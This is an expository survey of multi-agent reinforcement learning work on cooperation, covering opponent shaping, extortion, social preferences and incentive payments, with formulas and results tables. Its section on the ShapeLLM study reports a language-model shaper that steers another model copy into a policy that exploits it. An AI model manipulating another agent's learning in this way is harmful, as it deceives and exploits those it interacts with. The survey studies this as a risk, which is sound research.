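An independent learner often improves its policy by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its parameters would most increase its return. It computes this direction as if the other agent's policy were fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) instead has the agent maximise the return it would get after the other agent's next learning step. The agent's own behaviour partly determines that step, so the agent has a reason to behave in ways that teach the other something useful.

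For player 1, this method (LOLA for short) changes the policy by

Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

- θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, such as network weights, and Δθ₁ is the change to θ₁.
- V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected discounted returns. Each depends on both θ₁ and θ₂.
- ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂.
- δ is player 1's learning rate, and η is the learning rate that player 1 expects player 2 to use.
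- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that it can multiply the matrix after it.

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second is the product of ∇₂V₁, which measures how player 1's return changes with player 2's parameters, and ∇₁∇₂V₂, which measures how player 1's parameters affect player 2's gradient and therefore what player 2 learns next.

Suppose player 2 can help player 1, and player 1 can then return the help. Helping costs 1 point and gives the other player 3. Player 2 helps with probability q, and player 1 returns help with probability k, so

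V₁ = 3q − kq

V₂ = 3kq − q

Suppose k and q are both 0.5 and both learning rates are 0.1. Player 1 loses points by returning help, so its plain gradient for k is −q = −0.5, and an independent learner would reciprocate less. Player 1's return rises by 3 − k = 2.5 per unit of q, and player 2's gradient, 3k − 1, rises by 3 per unit of k. The shaping term is then 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.75, which brings the total gradient to +0.25. Multiplying this by the learning rate δ gives a step of 0.025, which raises k from 0.5 to 0.525.

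Player 1 becomes more reciprocal even though it doesn't value player 2's points. It gains from this because player 2 learns to help more only while k is above 1/3. An independent learner in player 1's place would keep lowering k until it fell below 1/3, and player 2 would then learn to stop helping.

The result depends on how fast player 1 expects player 2 to learn. If η were below 1/15, the shaping term would be smaller than 0.5 and player 1 would reciprocate less, because it would expect player 2 to learn too slowly for teaching to be worthwhile.

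### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player scores −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. The agents remembered only the previous round, so each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

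Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 points a round, which means they defected almost constantly. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81% of their policies matched tit-for-tat. When the LOLA agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, their average dropped to −1.17 and the share of tit-for-tat policies to 66%.

The next table shows each agent's points per round when different kinds of learners play each other, with the row agent's points first. A second-order LOLA agent models its partner as a LOLA learner.

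| | Against independent learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent that switches from independent learning to LOLA earns more whether its partner is an independent learner or a LOLA agent. LOLA is therefore the dominant choice between the two learning rules, as defection is between moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the pair's total is also highest when both choose LOLA. When one agent looked a further step ahead against a LOLA agent, both earned less. But all of these agents learn by following gradients, and Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

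The next experiment used the Coin Game, in which taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. The agents used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. At that rate, a pair earns about 60% of what perfect cooperators would earn from the same number of coins.

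To get this result, each LOLA agent needed access to the other's network parameters. When the agents instead had to estimate those parameters from observed behaviour, the share of coins they picked up that were their own colour fell to about 60%. At that share, their combined reward is only about 20% of what full cooperation would give, so LOLA lost most of its benefit.

### Two agents that underestimate each other

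A LOLA agent models its partner as an independent learner, which is wrong when the partner also uses LOLA. In the helping game, player 1 predicts that q will rise by 0.05. If player 2 also uses LOLA, q rises by only 0.035, because player 2 predicts that extra help would make player 1 cut its reciprocity faster. Player 2's error is larger, since it predicts that k will fall by 0.05 but k rises by 0.025.

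One possible fix is to stack the assumptions, so that a second-order agent expects a LOLA partner, a third-order agent expects a second-order partner, and so on. If the updates converge as the order increases, each agent eventually predicts the other correctly. But *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) showed that they don't always converge. In a simple game called Tandem, with an assumed learning rate of 1, the paper's measure of the mismatch between predicted and actual updates was 128 for LOLA, 512 for the third order and 131,072 for the sixth. With a rate of 0.1, the corresponding values were 0.08, 0.009 and 0.000002.

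COLA avoids this series of assumptions. It trains two neural networks to produce the two agents' updates, and penalises them when either update isn't the right response to the other. In Tandem, this reduced the mismatch to almost zero at every learning rate tested.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, COLA agents earned close to the best possible total but did not learn to reciprocate as tit-for-tat does, even though their predictions were correct. Two agents that always cooperate also earn a high total, so the total doesn't show whether an agent would resist a defector.

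COLA did not fix another of LOLA's flaws, which is that it can drive agents away from stable solutions of a game. Earlier researchers had suspected that LOLA's false assumption about the partner caused this, but Willi and colleagues proved that agents with correct predictions can have the same problem.

### When the same behaviour leads to a different lesson

A gradient depends on how a policy is written down as well as on how the policy behaves. In the helping game, suppose player 2 stores a number ψ and helps with probability q = ψ/2. If ψ is 1, player 2 behaves as before, but V₁ now rises by only 1.25 per unit of ψ, and player 2's gradient by only 1.5 per unit of k. The shaping term drops from 0.75 to 0.1 × 1.25 × 1.5, or about 0.19, and the total becomes −0.31, so player 1 now learns to reciprocate less.

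Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that this problem can determine whether agents cooperate. When they rewrote the five-number policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in a form that could express exactly the same behaviour, LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat in any of 20 runs. LOLA also failed with neural networks when the benefit of cooperation was small. The problem is worst when an agent has to infer its partner's policy, because many sets of parameters fit the same observed moves and LOLA may respond differently to each.

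Their method, POLA, limits how far a policy's behaviour can change in one update, instead of how far its parameters can move. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

return after the partner's next update − β × change in the agent's own behaviour

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The change in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over states. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The agent expects its partner to solve a similar problem. The expression depends only on how the policies behave, so policies that behave alike lead to updated policies that behave alike, if there is a single best solution. An exact solution is usually infeasible, so in practice the agent approximates it with many small gradient steps.

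With these approximations, POLA agents found tit-for-tat with both tables and neural networks, and they did only slightly worse when Zhao and colleagues rewrote the tables. In a harder version of the repeated game, the agents' networks could use every earlier round. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other but usually defected against a program that always defects, so their cooperation was conditional. LOLA agents often learned to defect against each other.

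Zhao and colleagues also used a Coin Game on a 3-by-3 grid, where perfect cooperators average a third of a point each per step. POLA pairs came close to this maximum and stopped cooperating with a program that took every coin. LOLA pairs cooperated less, though Zhao and colleagues warn against directly comparing these results with the 2017 LOLA results. When POLA agents had to infer each other's policies from observed moves, they cooperated only slightly less.

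POLA's main drawback is that each update requires many simulated games. The experiments also gave the agents full knowledge of how the environment works. Zhao and colleagues left larger games such as Harvest and Clean Up to future work.

### Shaping over many episodes

LOLA accounts for only one learning step by the partner, but teaching a partner can take many more. An agent may have to give up reward in early episodes to change what its partner does in later ones. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a whole series of episodes as one long game. The partner updates its policy after each episode, and the shaping agent tries to maximise its own total reward over the series. The shaping agent can learn by trial and error which behaviour changes the partner's policy in its favour, without knowing the partner's learning rule or calculating the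 partner's gradients.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) explains that M-FOS combines an inner agent, which plays the game, with an outer agent, which sets or adjusts the inner agent's policy. The paper notes that M-FOS outperformed LOLA in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but is hard to scale to larger problems because of this two-agent structure.

Khan and colleagues simplified the design in 2024 with a method called Shaper, which needs only one recurrent network. The network receives information about what has happened in the current episode, which it needs for strategies such as tit-for-tat. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next, so it can also track how the partner is changing.

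Other researchers have applied shaping to games with shared resources and public goods. Duque and colleagues tested their method, Advantage Alignment (2024), in Commons Harvest, and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* studies a reduced version of Clean Up.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) places these two methods in different families. Advantage Alignment builds the partner's learning step into the agent's own update, as LOLA does, so it needs an assumption about how the partner learns. Learning-aware policy gradients train the agent across several of the partner's updates, as M-FOS does. This requires dividing agents into shapers, which update slowly, and independent learners, which update often.

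### Shaping as exploitation

An agent that can teach its partner to cooperate can also teach it to accept a bad deal. In the helping game, player 2 learns to help whenever k is above 1/3. If player 1 fixes k at 0.4, player 2 eventually helps every time. Player 1 then earns 2.6 points a round and player 2 earns 0.2, whereas each would earn 2 if player 1 always returned the help.

Researchers call this extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2012. An extortionist cooperates just often enough to make cooperation its partner's best reply, and takes the larger share of what the two gain over mutual defection. The partner still does better than under mutual defection, just as the independent learner in the earlier table did better with a LOLA partner (−1.54) than with another independent learner (−1.99).

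Garcia Segura and colleagues found much harsher exploitation between language models. They adapted M-FOS and Shaper into a method called ShapeLLM and tested it on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, in repeated games with two moves. Two copies of the model played each other, each naming its move with a single word or letter. One copy was an independent learner, which saw the rules and the previous round's moves and updated after every 20-round episode. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so its training accounted for how its partner had changed in the meantime.

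The table shows average points per round after training.

| Game | Two independent learners (each) | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the shaper's partner loses whatever the shaper gains.

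The scores in the first row fit payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, with a partner that almost always cooperates and a shaper that almost never does. This goes beyond extortion, because the partner scored less than the 1 point a round it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. If the partner had averaged at least 1, the shaper could not have averaged more than about 3.67. The shaper got 3.96 because its partner had learned a policy that was bad for the partner.

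The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back to a level at which the partner kept cooperating, and finally stopped most of its remaining cooperation. Partners that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time all ended with an average of 0.07 points or less. The shaper's extra information can't explain the result alone, because when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two independent learners a summary of the current episode, that learner did not become an effective shaper.

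The same method helped both players in Stag Hunt. Without a shaper, 90% of runs ended with both agents hunting hare, but pairs with a shaper consistently learned to hunt stag together. The outcome depends on the shaper's objective, and in Stag Hunt, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best outcome for the shaper is also the best for its partner.

To test this, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest reward, and left the partner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then taught its partner to cooperate and cooperated too. The partner earned 2.86 points a round, compared with 1 when neither agent was a shaper. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points would not have led to mutual cooperation, because the shaper would then do best to cooperate even with a partner that defects, and the partner would do best to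 defect.

Exploitation is therefore a danger of opponent shaping, at least for a learner that adapts to a partner without considering why the partner behaves as it does. The tests used a single small model, so they don't show whether larger models would be easier or harder to exploit. They also used games with only two moves, and the shaper's partner never shaped it in return.

### When both agents shape

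Two inflexible extortionists would gain nothing from each other. If each insists on gaining twice as much as the other, measured from the payoff for mutual defection, both demands can be met only if both gain zero.

Agents that are still learning can get out of this deadlock. Weis and colleagues summarise an explanation from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, in which an agent does best against an independent learner by extorting it. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other into a more cooperative policy. Training therefore needs both independent learners, which give an agent a reason to move from constant defection to extortion, and other shapers, which then turn extortion into cooperation.

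Weis and colleagues at Google tested whether this process needs a special method for shaping. Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of partner they faced.

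The researchers tried two learning methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy gradient method. In predictive policy improvement (PPI), a network learns to predict how a game will continue, and the agent favours moves that lead to high rewards in simulated continuations. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The A2C agents were ordinary independent learners, so their cooperation came from the variety of partners.

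Weis and colleagues then used PPI agents to examine the process one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to recognise a strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. Its network weights did not change during the game, so it was adapting through its memory of earlier rounds, which researchers call in-context learning.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. The frozen agent could still adapt within a game, so the new one could steer it much as player 1 steered player 2 in the helping game.
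3. They paired two such extortionists and let both keep learning. Each drew more cooperation from the other within a game, and the updates between games strengthened this tendency until both cooperated.

Two further experiments removed parts of the set-up. In one, the researchers told each agent at the start of a game who its partner was, including the exact probabilities if the partner played a fixed strategy. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so that agents met only other learning agents. Both experiments ended in mutual defection.

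This is probably because neither version gave the agents much need to adapt during a game. An agent that knows it faces another learner can keep a separate policy for that case, and an agent that never meets varied partners doesn't need to tell them apart. A partner can't extort an agent that doesn't adapt. In this experiment, the agents cooperated only when their training also left them open to extortion.

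Even with the right mixture of partners, cooperation can break down. When Weis and colleagues repeated the three steps with A2C, the extortionist earned about 1.25 points a round from the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI extortionist. In the third step, the A2C pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection.

In these studies, two shapers have reached cooperation when each kept responding to the other's behaviour and could predict or discover how the other would respond. LOLA agents given each other's exact parameters usually met both conditions in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they cooperated much less in the Coin Game when they had to estimate those parameters. The agents in the two further experiments by Weis and colleagues probably didn't keep responding to their partners, because they had little incentive to do so.

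Weis and colleagues describe varied partners as a scalable route to cooperation, but they tested this only in the repeated matrix game. In that game, five random numbers are enough to produce a new strategy, and every move is either cooperation or defection. In Clean Up, an agent with random network weights would mostly wander, so researchers would first have to build partners that differ in how much they clean and how they respond to free-riders. The learning agents would then have to recognise these differences from movements they only partly see.

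## Does giving agents social preferences make them cooperate?

Opponent shaping changes how an agent pursues its reward. Researchers can also change the reward itself. Eccles and colleagues did so with an intrinsic reward for reciprocity, and others have used one for outcomes such as equal shares. The agent learns to maximise the sum:

training reward = game reward + intrinsic reward

The game's payoffs stay the same, and researchers still use them to score the agents. Unlike a payment between players, the intrinsic reward does not come out of another agent's reward.

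Agents trained with social preferences have cooperated in both Clean Up and Commons Harvest, but a preference that works in one game often fails in the other. It is also hard to tell whether the extra reward changes the agents' incentives or just makes cooperation easier to learn.

The simplest way to give agents social preferences is the reward sharing described earlier, which Du and colleagues call altruism. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) connects such methods to the work of the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut, who argued that people act on how they personally value a game's payoffs (the "effective matrix") rather than on the payoffs themselves (the "given matrix").

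### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues used a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. An agent loses reward when it earns less than others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy, and when it earns more, which they call guilt. For agent i in a group of N, the training reward at each step is

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

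Here rᵢ is the agent's game reward at that step, α is the strength of envy and β the strength of guilt. The comparison uses smoothed rewards, which the agent updates at every step:

eᵢ ← γλeᵢ + rᵢ

The discount factor γ and a second constant λ determine how quickly old rewards fade. Without smoothing, an agent would count as ahead of the others only in the step when it ate an apple.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt and envy have opposite effects. With the standard payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent that defects on a cooperator ends up 4 points ahead, so its effective payoff is 4 − 4β and the exploited cooperator's is −4α. Greed is therefore 1 − 4β and fear is 1 + 4α. If β is above 1/4, guilt removes greed and turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Envy only adds to fear, so it can't promote cooperation unless the agent has some way to act against whoever is ahead.

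The next table applies the formula to three agents with smoothed rewards of 6, 3 and 0. It uses α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results.

| Agent | Smoothed reward | Envy penalty | Guilt penalty | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.025 × (3 + 6) = 0.225 | 0.225 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 | 0.025 × 3 = 0.075 | 7.575 |
| C | 0 | 2.5 × (6 + 3) = 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 |

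A's penalty at each step is small compared with the 1 point it gets for an apple, but the penalty recurs at every step. Suppose smoothed rewards shrink by 2.5% a step. If A eats one more apple and stays ahead, the extra guilt penalty adds up to about 2 points over the following steps, twice the reward for the apple.

C can reduce its envy by fining A. The beam takes 1 point from C and 50 from A, so A's smoothed reward falls to about −44 and C's to −1. C's total penalty then drops from 22.5 to about 11, and most of what remains is envy of B.

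### Why guilt helped in one game and envy in the other

In Clean Up, an agent that picks apples while others clean gets ahead of them and incurs a guilt penalty almost at once. The quickest way to reduce the penalty is to clean, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat. The two regular cleaners mentioned earlier emerged in groups where all five agents had the guilt term. Envy did not help in this game. Fining a free-rider lowers its score but doesn't make cleaning more rewarding.

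In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it, because an agent's lead changes quickly and depends on exactly where apples are growing. Envy worked much better, and one envious agent among five was enough. It fined agents soon after they overharvested, but the group lost a lot of reward to these fines.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports that inequity-averse agents scored 275 in Clean Up and 750 in Harvest. The paper's own selfish agents scored 89 and 485.

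To find out why the penalties worked, Hughes and colleagues delayed them. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Clean Up, and delayed envy no longer led to effective fines in Harvest. The agents still lost reward for inequality, only later, so a change in what they valued can't be the whole explanation. An immediate penalty also makes learning easier, because an agent that overharvests would otherwise have to connect eating an apple with a shortage hundreds of steps later.

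### Rewarding influence

Inequity-averse agents need to know what everyone else has earned. Jaques and colleagues avoided this by rewarding an agent for its effect on what others do. Their measure is counterfactual, because it compares the action the agent took with the actions it could have taken instead:

1. Agent k acts, and agent j's policy gives the probability of each of j's possible actions in response.
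2. The method replaces k's action with alternatives and works out j's response to each.
3. It averages these responses, weighted by how likely k was to take each action. The result describes what j would do without knowing k's action.
4. The influence reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the response in step 1 and the average in step 3, added up over all the other agents.

Suppose k is equally likely to move or stand still. Agent j heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stands still, so the average is 0.5. When k moves, k's influence reward is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j ignored k, the reward would be 0. If k moved 90% of the time, moving would earn only about 0.025, because j would learn little from it. An agent therefore gains most when its actions vary and others respond differently to each.

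One agent in Clean Up learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements showed other agents that there were apples they couldn't see.

The researchers tested three versions. The basic one calculated influence directly from the other agents' policies. In the second, agents sent each other symbols and earned the influence reward for the effect these had. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and calculated its influence from those predictions.

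| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from own predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the selfish agents, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found. For Harvest, they also excluded runs in which an agent never learned to pick apples, because a group with one fewer harvester can score very highly without anyone cooperating.

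*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that an agent earns the influence reward whether or not its influence helps anyone. In one test, an agent could eat unlimited apples or first free a partner trapped in a box. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. They opened it because a freed partner behaves differently from a trapped one, and locking a partner in could earn the same reward.

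Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative, but argue that messages avoid this problem because a listener learns only from its game reward and can ignore messages that don't help it. In line with this, the agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. The argument depends on agents meeting repeatedly, because a speaker doesn't lose future influence by misleading a listener it will never meet again.

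### A preferred share of the reward

In psychology, a person's social value orientation is their preference for how to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues turned it into an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

Each agent has a target angle that represents how reward should be split between it and the others, and it loses reward in proportion to how far the actual split is from that target. A target of 0° means the agent gets all the reward, 45° means it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° means the others get everything.

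For the three agents with smoothed rewards of 6, 3 and 0, the angles are 14°, 45° and 90°. If all three have a target of 45°, B, the agent with 3, has no penalty, because the other two also average 3. Inequity aversion penalizes B for both envy and guilt, because it compares B with each of the others separately.

The angle also stays the same if everyone's reward changes by the same proportion, so an agent with a 45° target gets no closer to it when the whole group's rewards rise this way. This may help explain why groups where everyone had this target did little better than selfish ones.

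McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. The agents played Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total reward, with equality in brackets, where 1 means equal rewards.

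| Targets | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Uniform altruists produced a lot of reward but distributed it very unequally. They can't all leave the reward to others, because somebody has to eat the apples. Most served the group, while a few specialised in collecting the reward. Jaques and colleagues had a similar problem with agents trained on a mixture of their own and the group's reward. No group that scored above 20 in Clean Up had five agents with positive scores.

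The researchers compared individual agents in two mixed populations with an average target of 75°. In Clean Up, agents with higher targets cleaned more and set off for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents.

McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the more even results, but their evidence for this is weak. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations' advantage over uniform altruists may come from their lower average target. They did train both kinds at 45°, and the totals were close. Among mixed populations with high averages, more variation slightly raised the median agent's reward in HarvestPatch but had no clear effect in Clean Up.

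### Fairness between unequal agents

Giving agents a preference for equal rewards assumes that an agent with less has been treated badly. Demir and colleagues tested a different case, in which some agents earn less for the same work. In their Harvest game, five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5.

With inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for earning less that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With a social value orientation of 45°, both types fired equally often, but the low earners aimed at the high earners. Removing a high earner from play reduced the earnings gap, so a reward intended to promote fairness gave the low earners a reason to attack.

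The proposed correction compares each agent with its own record:

ê = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

Suppose a low earner has a smoothed reward of 2, with past values from 0 to 3, and a high earner has a smoothed reward of 6, with past values from 0 to 9. The raw gap is 4 points, but both have a corrected value of 2/3, so neither has cause for guilt or envy. Demir and colleagues also let the strength of the preference differ between agents. Their agents don't need to know everyone's rewards, and instead use estimates that they pass on when they can see each other.

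With all three changes, the low earners no longer singled out the high earners in Harvest, and returns rose. In Coins with unequal rewards, two agents using the corrected form of inequity aversion both learned to take only their own colour. The correction may work less well for an agent that has always done badly, because its maximum is low and a poor reward can count as a good one.

### Altruism and fairness combined

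An altruist may do all the work while its partner does none. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* tries to prevent this by combining altruism with a preference for equality. For two agents with positive returns, the formula is

u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a measures selfishness, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. In Clean Up, the researchers used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, splitting 100 points equally is worth 50 to the agent. Giving all the points to the partner is worth about 17 to the agent, and keeping them all is worth 0.2. With ρ = 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum, and the agent would most prefer to give its partner all 100 points, which is worth 70 to the agent. The method applies the formula to whole returns, including future rewards, while inequity aversion uses only rewards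 already received.

The main test was a harder version of Clean Up in which half of all cleaning attempts failed. A run counted as mutual cooperation if each agent tried to clean at least 50 times per episode.

| Agents | Runs in which both cleaned (of 10) | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 0.31 |
| Group reward | 0 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0.12 |

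In every run with selfish agents or a group reward, one agent cleaned and the other free-rode. When cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs with the combined method, compared with three with inequity aversion. In further runs that separated the two preferences, more altruism increased the amount of cleaning, while more fairness divided it more evenly without changing the total much.

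In Harvest, the combined method scored 0.72 per step and the other methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58, but this comparison used only one random seed. The paper appeared in 2026 with the header of a 2022 conference, and the most recent method it compares against is inequity aversion.

### Caring only about some of the others

In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed 5 to 20 agents in networks and added certain neighbours' rewards to each agent's own reward. They trained the agents in Harvest and Clean Up with five random seeds.

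When agents cared about all their direct neighbours, one of the best-connected agents became the main cleaner and earned the least. In a star-shaped network of five agents, the central one did nothing but clean in all five runs. This happened because it gained from every apple eaten, while each outer agent gained only from apples that it or the central agent ate.

In a second set of runs, agents cared only about neighbours with whom they formed a triangle of three mutually connected agents. Some agents inside the triangles cleaned, while those outside never did and benefited from their work. In a third set, agents cared about neighbours on the shortest path to the network's most central agent. That agent became a free-rider because others cleaned for its benefit. Cleaning made up at most about 3% of its combined count of cleaning actions and apples.

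### Has the designer put the cooperation in?

If a designer rewards agents for equality or for other agents' gains, it is hardly surprising that some of them cooperate. Such an experiment can't explain where cooperative preferences come from, because the designer supplied them.

Social preferences do not always produce cooperation. Envy failed in Clean Up, guilt did little in Harvest, and a preference for equal rewards made low earners attack high earners. These experiments can show which preferences support cooperation in a given game, and through what behaviour. They are less informative about how easily cooperation arises, because researchers tuned the preferences to get it. Hughes and colleagues searched over values of α and β, and McKee and colleagues chose the preference strength that gave uniform altruists the highest total reward.

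Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried to answer the objection by letting preferences evolve. A small neural network turned all the players' recent or expected rewards into an intrinsic reward. During their lifetimes, agents learned how to act, while selection and random mutation changed the reward network's weights over a longer period.

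Evolutionary theory predicts that altruism won't evolve this way if agents meet at random and selection favours those with the highest individual return. An altruist bears the cost of helping, and selfish agents benefit as much as other altruists do. The researchers therefore tried two other arrangements:

- Agents played with others that had recently been about as cooperative as they were. In Clean Up, the measure was how often an agent cleaned.
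- All five players in an episode shared one reward network but had separate policies. Selection judged each policy by its own agent's return and each reward network by the whole group's.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues report that the shared reward networks resolved both dilemmas without a hand-written preference. This partly answers the objection. The designer no longer chooses guilt or envy, but still chooses to select reward networks for how much they help the group. The first arrangement also relies on the designer, who has to supply a reliable sign of cooperativeness. Both arrangements have counterparts in biology, where cooperators may seek each other out and groups may compete, so they could help explain how social preferences arise in nature. But neither shows that such preferences would arise among learners that meet at random and whose success depends only on their own rewards.

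### Selfish agents in the group

Others can easily exploit an agent that accepts a lower reward for their sake. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since guilt worked in Clean Up only when the whole group had it. The same problem arose within a single group in Gao and Ventresca's triangles, where agents that cared about nobody else ate apples without cleaning.

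Shared reward networks don't test whether a selfish agent can exploit a cooperative group, because all agents in an episode have the same preferences. The mixed populations of McKee and colleagues are a better test, but not a severe one. In populations with an average target of 75°, almost every agent had a target above 45°, so there were hardly any selfish agents to exploit the others. When the average was 45° or lower, the totals in Clean Up were close to zero.

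*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes the link between diverse preferences and success with new partners as under-explored.

The best evidence that social preferences can survive among selfish agents comes from Harvest, where one envious agent kept four others from exhausting the apples. Those four had no preference for fairness, but they held back because the envious agent fined them for overharvesting.

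## Do payments, contracts, sanctions or a choice of partner work better?

Fines from one envious agent were enough to restrain the selfish agents in Harvest. Other researchers have looked for the same effect without relying on social preferences by letting agents pay each other, sign contracts, punish in public or choose their partners.

Each of these methods has produced cooperation in some settings. Binding contracts have the strongest theoretical guarantee and have done best in the studies that compare several methods. They also require the most, because someone must define defection in advance and be able to move rewards between agents.

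### Paying another agent to help

An agent that picks apples in Clean Up has a reason to pay another agent to clean the river, but it may never learn to do so. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that an ordinary learner looks for actions that raise its reward within an episode, while a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually in later episodes. The payer bears the cost immediately and may not connect it with the later benefit.

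Their method, LIO, gives each agent two networks. One is an ordinary policy. The other, the incentive function, takes in the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions, and sets a payment for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy, counting the payments it received as reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
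4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the new episode, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first.

This is a form of opponent shaping, but the agent influences its partner's learning through payments instead of through its moves in the game.

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a small game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent has to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door. Leaving earns 10 points and pulling the lever loses 1, so the best possible total is 9. Independent learners ended with negative totals because neither would pull the lever for the other. Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to 9, and close to 8 in a version where two agents had to pull the lever for a third. Agents whose ordinary actions included giving each other rewards sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between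 runs.

In a two-player version of Clean Up, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. For much of training, the payer gave more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it also paid for misses, probably because its partner had stopped missing, so it no longer needed to distinguish hits from misses.

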